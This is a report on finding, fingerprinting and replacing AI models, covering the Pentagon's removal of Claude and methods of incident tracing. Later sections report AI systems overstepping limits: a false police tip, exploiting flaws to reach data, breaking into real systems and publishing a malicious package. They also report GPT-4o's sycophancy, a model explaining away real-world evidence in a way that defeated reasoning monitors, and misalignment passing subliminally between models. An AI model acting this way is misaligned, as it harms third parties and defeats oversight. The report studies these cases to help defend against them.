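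The best known was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and selecting targets. People knew that Maven used Claude without needing an inventory, so the work was in replacing it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine said it would take minutes. But two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, and one said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

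The new arrangement then needed approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

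Some of the delay was due to reluctance. Reuters' sources said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Other officials complied at once and went back to doing some tasks by hand in Excel. A slow unit might have known exactly where it used Claude, so we can't judge the quality of its inventory from its delay.

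The armed services also moved away from Claude at different speeds, even within the same software. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports a 20 March interview in which a Marine Corps colonel said that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. Reuters had reported the day before that the military was still using Claude. An inventory entry listing Claude as part of Maven could therefore have been correct for one service and wrong for another.

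The dates alone can't separate these causes. Suppose one unit spends 150 days looking for Claude and 30 replacing it, while another finds it in a day and spends 179 days replacing it and getting the replacement approved. Both finish on day 180, but only the first has an inventory problem. Telling them apart would require a record of when each unit completed its list of where it used Claude, as well as when it stopped using the model. The department has published neither.

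Phasing Claude out gradually made forgotten programs harder to find, because any program that called Claude would have kept working during the phase-out. If the department had cut off access for an hour, such a program would have failed and its users would probably have complained. Finding missing inventory entries this way takes little effort, and the Department of Health and Human Services did something similar when it shut off general staff access immediately. But commanders would not have welcomed a test that interrupted software in use in a war.

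### Conflicting accounts of how it ended

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave most of the publicly available figures on the removal's progress. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* relays Michael's late-August interview with Breitbart, and Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports what he told journalists on 10 September.

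The BBC reported how the removal ended. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarises the BBC report, and a shorter summary on the Korean site iNews24 dates that report to 5 October.

| When | Who | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Michael, to Breitbart | Over 90% of Anthropic's software deleted; the rest to go by the end of September |
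| 10 September | Michael, to reporters | About 90% moved; all Maven and Palantir work moved "months ago" |
| Until early October | Several unnamed sources, to the BBC | Claude still in use, including in operations against Iran |
| 5 October | Pentagon officials, to the BBC | The department has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Michael was speaking loosely both times and may have been describing different things, so his two percentages don't necessarily mean that progress stalled or slightly reversed over the two weeks. Harici's account concerns software in all the department's systems, while Vincent's concerns classified ones.

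More seriously, he did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. It could be systems, users, contracts or the volume of work. If Maven handled 90% of the military's requests to Claude, moving Maven alone would have justified the figure, even if a hundred smaller systems had not moved. Whatever the unit, the percentage could only cover uses the department knew about. Suppose it had 200 uses, knew of 180 and had moved 162. It could truthfully report 90%, but the real figure would be 81%, and nobody would be working on the 20 uses it didn't know about.

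This is less detailed than what the Y2K programme provided. In January 2000, John Hamre could say that the department had 2,101 mission-critical systems and that one had failed significantly. For Claude, the public has had a percentage with no total. That may not be surprising, since GAO found in 2022 that the department had no high-level plan for improving its AI inventory.

The BBC's sources are harder to reconcile with Michael's statement about Maven. 吳 mentions that Claude was deeply integrated into the military's main intelligence and data systems, and that sources said it was still used for such work until early October. If that work included Maven, either Michael or the sources were wrong, or only some Maven users had changed models. If the work was on other systems, both accounts could be accurate, since by Michael's figure about a tenth of the move was unfinished. Michael had an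 interest in reporting success. The sources were anonymous, and any who disliked the ban had an interest in suggesting that it was failing.

The BBC's report came 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and six days after the deadline in the second memo. iNews24 reports a delay of about two months from an original plan to finish in August, though it was closer to five weeks. The department still finished sooner than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months implied. It may have hurried the approvals, or his estimate may have been for a more difficult kind of replacement.

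The phrase "stopped using" also has limits. It comes from the organisation that set itself the task, and no independent body has published a count of what it found, removed or missed. Accounts of the announcement also do not give the number of contractors that had certified by then. An order to remove Claude from the department's systems could not cover everything its staff used. At a conference in September, an official with access to the military's own AI service told Vincent they paid for Claude at home and could do as much work with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government computers. The official did not say whether any of the work done at home was for the government.

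Michael drew a different lesson, that the military should never have depended on one model. It now uses models from several companies, so losing any one of them should do less damage. Using several models should also make the next search harder. In February, anyone looking for the language model on a classified network was almost certainly looking for Claude. Now the department will need to know which model each system calls, and also which version if the problem is a fault in one version rather than a dispute with one company.

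### Antivirus software and Chinese models

In 2017 the US government had carried out a similar removal of antivirus programs made by the Russian company Kaspersky. On 13 September that year the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01, which gave civilian agencies 30 days to identify Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. Because the search had its own deadline, officials could report its results once that deadline passed. In November Jeanette Manfra, who ran the department's cybersecurity work, told Congress that about 15% of agencies had found Kaspersky products. That figure also came from self-reports, but it was better evidence about the search than a percentage of work "transitioned".

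Antivirus software is much easier to find than a hosted model, because it installs files with known names that an administrator can scan for across thousands of machines. The directive also excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, which would have been the hardest to find. Congress later passed a broader ban that covered products Kaspersky had developed in whole or in part. The Claude order was similarly broad from the start, and it required contractors to search for a technology that is harder to detect.

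Chinese open-weight models would be harder still to remove. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on these models and that removing them later would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen made this forecast while arguing for a ban on the models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Claude removal does not confirm their forecast, since the department says it finished in a little over seven months.

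But the military had advantages that a search for Chinese models would lack. It was looking for one company's products, many of which had an account, a bill or a security approval attached. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs none of these, and can pass it on inside a product with a new name, as Cursor did with Kimi. A contractor asked to certify that it has no Chinese models could search its own machines for known files, but to find a derived model it would need an honest supplier or a way to recognise the model from its behaviour or weights. Replacing a downloaded model would be less urgent than replacing Claude in one respect, because the model keeps working whatever its maker or a government decides. A company could replace it at its own pace, but could also leave it running for years without noticing.

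## Experiments in recognising a model from its outputs or weights

When a model's name is missing or misleading, an investigator can try to identify the model by fingerprinting, which uses characteristics the model already has. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes this from watermarking, in which somebody deliberately adds a mark to a model or its text. Fingerprinting therefore doesn't require the provider to have prepared anything.

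Asking a model what it is produces answers too vague to identify one faulty version. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to several open-weight models 500 times each. The models gave at most the name of their model family and its developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. They answered questions about technical details, such as the number of parameters, correctly less than 5% of the time.

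### Which known model is behind this service?

A program called LLMmap sends a service eight prompts that different models tend to answer differently. It compares the answers with those of each model in its database and returns the closest match. It only needs to be able to send prompts and read replies.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. Three ran the advertised model and three secretly ran another. LLMmap was right in 96% of its decisions. It wrongly flagged services running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. But the researchers had copied the three substitutions from LLMmap's own findings about real resellers, so the test couldn't show how well LLMmap handles a model missing from its database.

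The three real resellers sold unofficial access to well-known models. Of the 24 services that Zhang and colleagues checked, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Yet these versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, a much smaller drop than one would expect from such a small model. They may have been running a model missing from LLMmap's reference set, in which case LLMmap would have returned the closest match in the set. The 11 mismatches are therefore better evidence that a service differed from the official one than of which model it was running.

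A correct match doesn't guarantee normal behaviour either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering.

Researchers can also tell models apart with much simpler prompts. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number, colour or city, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours particular answers. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner then guessed that each model belonged to the same family as the model with the most similar answers. This was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4%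 by chance. Collecting all the answers cost less than $35.

The method turned up one case that resembles Composer 2. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers were as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner stresses that such results are not accusations. Similar answers don't prove a common origin, but they would give an investigator a reason to ask Writer about the similarity. The method can also miss a known derivative. A search for Llama would have missed one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which Nvidia documents as a derivative of Llama 3.3, because its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama model's.

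Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, because their answers depend on hidden steps. The results may not apply to those models.

### Is this the same model as the reference?

Here the investigator has a trusted copy of one model, called the reference, and wants to know whether a service is running the same model. The reference can be the provider's own service or downloaded weights. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers from the same model will differ. A statistical test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

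Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list. Suppose one prompt offers the letters A, B and C. These numbers are invented:

| Answer | Reference (1,000 answers) | Service (50 answers) | Expected from the service if the models are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 15 | 29.3 |
| B | 300 | 25 | 15.5 |
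| C | 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

The expected numbers come from pooling both sets of answers. For each cell, the test squares the gap between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The total over all six cells, including the three for the reference, is about 18. If the models were the same, a total that large would occur about once in 8,000 tries, so the investigator can be fairly confident that something is different. Miao and colleagues use five such prompts and combine the results so that one strong difference counts even if the other four prompts show none.

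Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer texts. They ask both models to continue 25 extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each. They then line up pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where the text matches. The test statistic is

distance = (average match within the reference's answers) + (average match within the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two).

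If the models are the same, answers from different sets match about as often as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. The researchers can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time to see how large it could get by chance.

None of these tests needs more than text replies and a trusted reference. Their error rates were:

| Experiment | Models | Flagged as different when the same | Passed as the same when different |
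|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Five open-weight models, compared with compressed or watermarked copies | 5% by design | 23% (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues' trial of Gao and colleagues' test | Three honest and three dishonest services | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Miao and colleagues | 16 models, compared in 240 pairings | 5% by design | About 0.5% at most, for the four models with detailed results |
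| Bruckner | 165 models | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a compressed copy is much harder to tell from the original than a different company's model is. Bruckner's two rates are equal because he set the threshold to make them equal. Miao and colleagues report that more than 99.5% of decisions were correct for each of those four models. Only one-sixteenth of that score came from comparing a model with itself, so the false-alarm rate could be up to 8%.

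In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though the company did not learn of the study until its release. The companies whose services failed may have compressed the weights to save money or made a mistake with the settings, rather than swapped the model.

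These tests can flag a model as different when only its instructions or settings have changed, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them on embedded models. Miao and colleagues measured how often this happens. When they gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or a long piece of irrelevant context, every test flagged it as a different model. DeepSeek Flash was flagged at least 99% of the time after moderate changes, such as requiring answers in a fixed format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was flagged less often, but even minor changes caused flags in up to 31% of tests.

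A supplier of claims software will almost certainly have written its own instructions for the model, and the customer can't remove them. If a test then wrongly reports that the model is different, an investigator searching for a faulty model will miss a place where it is used, which is worse than the false alarm the same error would cause in an audit of a reseller. Comparing the product with a reference model given the same instructions would work better, but probably only the supplier has those instructions.

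The tests are also too strict about compression for this purpose. A compressed copy of a faulty model may well have the same fault, so a search should find it. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell compressed models from the originals by their text, but they did no better than chance. That is bad for a customer who has paid for the full model, but it suggests that a search based on writing style could also find compressed copies.

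Investigators could identify a model more easily if every service reported the probability that the model gave to each word, which reveals much more about the weights than the words alone do. Some services report these probabilities, but according to Cai and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock did in March 2025. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that does not need the service to report them, but the investigator must run a genuine copy of the model, which is possible only if the weights are public.

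Cai and colleagues see more promise in special hardware that can certify which code and weights it is running. In their benchmark, it cut a busy server's text output by less than 3%. A provider would have to install the hardware and agree to issue the certificates, but customers could then check a hosted model without inferring anything from its answers.

### Did this model come from that one?

A model that has been trained further will fail a strict same-model test, even though it may have inherited a fault from its parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) instead describes a test for unusually strong resemblance between a suspected parent and child. The test gives both models the same random snippets of text and counts how often they predict the same next word. It then makes the same comparison between the child and each of several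 control models, which are similar to the suspected parent but unrelated to the child. It reports a family relationship only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose a child model agrees with its suspected parent on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 38%. Chance would produce a gap of seven points or more about one time in six with 100 prompts, but only about once in 50 million with 3,000. The threshold also becomes stricter with more controls, since each added comparison could produce a large gap by chance.

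The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. When they didn't specify a suspected parent model, the method found 80% to 90% of the true relationships using 3,000 prompts, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were correct. When they did specify one, almost every relationship it reported was correct. The second test is closer to the situation of an investigator who already knows which model is faulty. But none of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so they were small compared with most commercial ones.

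With more prompts, the test found more of the real relationships but also reported slightly more false ones, because it began to detect resemblances that had other causes. Two medical models, for example, may give similar answers because they learned from similar textbooks. The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls on their more varied collection of models, fewer than 10% of the relationships the test reported were correct.

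An investigator who has both sets of weights can get a much clearer answer. A language model contains layers of small processing units, and training normally begins with random weights, so the order of the units is arbitrary. Further training changes the weights but keeps the units in the same order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, units tend to match those in the same position, whereas the matches between models that began separately are in random order. The test calculates the probability that a random order would line up this well.

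Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities so small that the computer rounded them off. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion word fragments, more than a third as many as in the original training. The user chooses the false-alarm rate. If the test reports a relationship only when the probability is below one in a million, it should wrongly report one for about one in a million unrelated pairs.

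The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the developers trained the models. A second test can compare models with different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, but its probabilities have no such guarantee. Both tests require the weights of both models, so a deployer could use them on files it has downloaded, but not on a hosted model or most purchased software. Someone hiding a model can also alter or disguise it in ways that weaken most of the tests described here, although Zhu and colleagues designed their second test to resist such changes.

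### Traits that pass through outputs

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one later learned from the other's outputs. That definition is reasonable for a test of weights, but it overlooks that a fault might spread from one model to another through those outputs.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too, and may begin a reply with "Purrfect!"

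A liking for cats is harmless, but models can pass on other traits in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies the transfer of misaligned behaviour through benign data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on a teacher model's answers to unrelated instructions, but stayed far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit misalignment from data that contain no misaligned outputs. A developer therefore can't rule out an inherited fault by reading the training data.

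Researchers disagree about when this happens. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must share their starting weights. *Beyond Owls* supports this view. When its student came from a different base model than the teacher, it counted letters with 9.5% accuracy after training, about the same as the 9.8% before.

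But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and design, and found that none of these had to match for transfer to occur. It also found that the effect does not depend on LoRA, a low-compute training method, contrary to the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The strict version of the theory, that transfer between unrelated models is impossible, is therefore probably wrong, since a single success is enough to refute it. Such transfer may still be uncommon, and the failure in *Beyond Owls* suggests that it often won't happen.

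An AIBOM's entry for a parent model should therefore cover teachers as well as the model that supplied the starting weights. Developers often fail to declare even the starting model. An investigator can't easily identify an undeclared teacher by testing weights. If the teacher and student share a base model, they will look related, but so will every other model made from that base. If they have different bases, the test should find them independent. The developer is the best source for this information, but may not know which model wrote the text in someone else's dataset.

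If a student model's teacher were listed, an investigator who knew of a fault in the teacher would know to test the student for it. Such a test is usually easier than working out where the student came from. The listing alone would not prove that the fault had passed to the student.

### How many of the flagged services would be right

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if the model is rare. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 services, of which 100 use the faulty model. The test catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 95 of the 100, plus 198 of the other 9,900. Only 32% of the 293 flagged services use the model.

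| Illustrative search of 10,000 services | Services that use the model | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test described above | 100 | 293 | 95 | 32% |
| The same test, with a more common model | 1,000 | 1,130 | 950 | 84% |
| A test with Bruckner's error rates (7.3% each way) | 100 | 815 | 93 | 11% |

The test is equally accurate in the first two rows, and only the number of services that use the model changes. A 7.3% error rate may be good enough for checking one suspicious reseller, but the last row shows why it is a poor basis for switching off hundreds of services.

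Testing weights largely avoids false alarms. At a threshold of one in a million, checking 9,900 unrelated model files would produce about 0.01 false alarms, provided that the test's assumptions hold. An organisation that can scan its own machines for model files should therefore test those first, and use the less reliable output tests for services whose weights it can't access.

For those services, a list of 293 suspects is still much better than a list of 10,000. The investigator can ask 293 suppliers which model they use, or test the suspects again. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would flag about 94 services, of which 90 would actually use the model. It would also wrongly clear about five services that use the model, in addition to the five that the first test missed. In practice, the mistakes would often be related,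 since built-in instructions that caused an error in the first test might well cause one in the second.

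## Incident reports: tracing a model that misbehaves

An incident usually starts with a complaint rather than the suspect model that fingerprinting starts from. A customer might say that an insurer refused a claim by citing a policy exclusion that does not exist. Someone then has to trace the complaint to a model version and find everyone else who uses that version.

This work has six steps, and the knowledge it needs is normally spread over several organisations:

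| Step | Provider | Cloud reseller | Software supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Knows which weights a model name led to on each date | Knows which version each deployment ran | Knows which model name its product requested | Knows when the trouble began |
| Find who runs it | Has a list of its own accounts | Has a list of its customers | Has a list of its customers | Knows where it uses the product and why |
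| Warn them | Can contact direct customers | Can contact its customers | Can contact its customers | Can contact staff and the people affected |
| Contain the harm | Can withdraw a hosted model | Can disable deployments | Can switch off a feature | Can stop acting on the outputs |
| Replace the model | Can offer another version | Can offer other models | Knows whether its product works with them | Knows whether the results are good enough |
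| Review past decisions | May have logs | May have logs | May have logs | Knows what it decided and whom it affected |

Suppose the insurer bought its claims software from a supplier, which switched the software to a new model version on 2 March. The software began to invent exclusions, and a clerk noticed on 20 March. The insurer can give the supplier that date and the product's release number. The supplier can look up which model its software called, then send the same claims to the old version and the new one. If only the new version invents exclusions, the model is the likely cause. If both do, the supplier should check its own instructions and the policy documents its software gives the model. Without this comparison, the supplier could warn thousands of customers about the wrong component.

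The provider can list the accounts that called the faulty version, but the supplier's account may be one entry covering hundreds of insurers. A useful warning to those insurers would give the version, the dates, the symptoms and a way to test for the fault. Before any of this, the insurer can contain the harm by having clerks check every refusal, even without knowing which model is involved. Replacing the model may take much longer, as it did when the US military removed Claude.

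The last step depends heavily on the first. If the insurer handles 300 claims a day and knows that the fault began on 2 March, it has about 5,400 claims to review. If it knows only that the software worked properly on 1 January, it has about 23,400.

### A fault the provider could withdraw alone

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, without needing any customer's inventory. An update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

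According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

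A customer would have struggled even to identify which version it was using. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it did not announce this one in advance. A company's inventory could have had the same correct entry, "ChatGPT, GPT-4o", before, during and after the fault.

OpenAI's tests had also missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

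Nobody seems to have carried out the final step. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some of them had presumably acted on bad advice. The company's longer account promises better tests and fuller announcements, but does not mention a review of what the model had told people. That would have been difficult, because only the users knew what they had done with the advice.

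### Finding misbehaviour in the logs

A provider can know exactly where its model is running and still take months to notice what it did. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, enter personal data or buy anything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

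According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By the reported dates, the delay was 81 days.

Several steps that are hard for most deployers were easy here because Anthropic was both provider and deployer. It knew the model's version and had a record of the run. The police had not bought or installed the model that sent the tip, so even a perfect inventory of their own AI would not have included it.

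Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of case and three others. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but it makes the company's judgement about impact hard for outsiders to check.

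Logs do not guarantee a complete search either. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, a research group, staff found other tests with internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had the best records of any company, but its initial list of tests to search was incomplete.

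Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring but weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like, and a search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

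Warning the victims also took effort. Tom's Hardware reported that two of the first three companies had not known about the break-ins and that the third could not be reached. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems had installed it. Investigators who trace a model's actions may therefore also have to search for what it left behind.

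### Weights that nobody can recall

The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained it on part of LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images. The model was already on other people's machines in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5, where feasible, unless they had added safety measures.

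Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, about eight months later. It described this as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. The removal stopped downloads from that page, but it could not affect the copies people already had or the models they had derived from it, and there was no list of owners to warn.

### How far a warning reaches

A provider that can't or won't switch a model off has to rely on warnings. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have 10 uses of a faulty model. The provider warns 600 of them directly. The other 400 bought the model through resellers and suppliers, who pass the warning on to 80% of them, or 320. Each warned deployer finds 70% of its uses.

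That makes 920 warned deployers with 9,200 uses, of which they find 6,440. The warning has reached about 64% of all 10,000 uses. Changing the assumptions shows where the losses occur:

| Illustrative case | Deployers warned | Share of all uses found |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | 920 | 64% |
| Resellers and suppliers pass on every warning | 1,000 | 70% |
| Warned deployers find 90% of their uses | 920 | 83% |
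| Both improvements | 1,000 | 90% |
| Two companies, each passing on 80%, stand between the provider and the 400 | 856 | 60% |
| Open-weight model, with a public notice that 300 deployers happen to see | 300 | 21% |

Of the 3,560 uses missed in the first case, 800 belong to deployers who never heard the warning and 2,760 to deployers who heard it but did not know about all their uses. Under these assumptions, better inventories would help more than better forwarding of warnings. The opposite would be true if most deployers bought through long chains of suppliers.

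The example optimistically assumes that every direct customer reads the warning and acts on it. Like Microsoft's retirement notices, a warning may reach only whoever manages the cloud subscription. A provider could ask customers to confirm receipt and telephone those who do not reply.

### Switching the model off

If the provider hosts the model, it can skip the warning and switch the model off, as long as any cloud companies that run copies do the same. All 10,000 uses then lose the faulty model, including the 3,560 that the warning would have missed. But nobody has prepared a replacement for those 3,560. One might be a script that sorts spreadsheets, and another might decide which patients a nurse calls first. Some applications will switch automatically to a different model, possibly one that nobody has tested for the job.

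On 12 June 2026, for a reason unrelated to any fault in the models, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

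A provider can see which accounts call a model, but an account doesn't necessarily show the user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. Anthropic could suspend access without that information or any customer's inventory, but doing so also cut off people the order didn't cover. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. Suddenly switching off a model can create new risks if customers use it for security work.

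Switching off a faulty model also does not undo the decisions it has already influenced. If each of the 10,000 uses had contributed to 20 decisions a day for 30 days, 6 million decisions would need review. The provider's logs might contain the model's answers, but they would not show which patients waited too long or which claimants went without money. A deployer that first learns of a use when it breaks may not have kept the records needed to identify those people.

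### How the problem differs from Y2K

People searching for the Y2K fault knew in advance what it was and when it would appear, and they could usually test for it by setting a clock forward. Someone tracing a misbehaving model may have none of these advantages. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Anthropic had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

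Even a known fault may not appear in every run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a deployer who ran the test once would have a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and ten independent runs would still leave about a 10% chance of missing the problem.

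These rates are high, and they come from an unusual setting in which the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. If a fault instead affected one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would miss it about 90% of the time, but a service handling 100,000 requests a day would produce about ten bad answers daily.

Context can also change how often a model misbehaves. When Anthropic restarted one of the break-ins from partway through and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. A model may therefore behave differently in a deployer's simulation than in real use. Y2K had a mild version of this problem, since whether a pump failed could depend on whether it was running at midnight, but engineers could work out why.

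The cause of a model's misbehavior is also harder to find than the cause of a Y2K bug. A programmer who located a two-digit year could usually see what was wrong with it. Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 tended to explain away evidence that its surroundings were real, and found no single root cause. Replacing the model doesn't necessarily remove the fault either. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

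But hosted models have two large advantages over 1990s equipment. First, a provider can update them remotely. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas the owner of a faulty controller often had to send someone to replace it. Second, the provider can search central logs, if it has kept them, for signs of a fault that nobody knew about when the model was running. Makers of embedded chips could not have searched 481 million records of what their products had done.

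The usefulness of logs depends on the methods for reading them. Anthropic found in tests that monitors reading a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its situation as a simulation. Its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Hosted models are therefore easier to repair than Y2K equipment once somebody has found the fault, but the fault may be much harder to find. Downloaded weights can have faults that are just as rare and hard to define, and their owners also have to find and replace each copy themselves.

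### Duties to report incidents

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents to governments. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for non-fatal harm to health.

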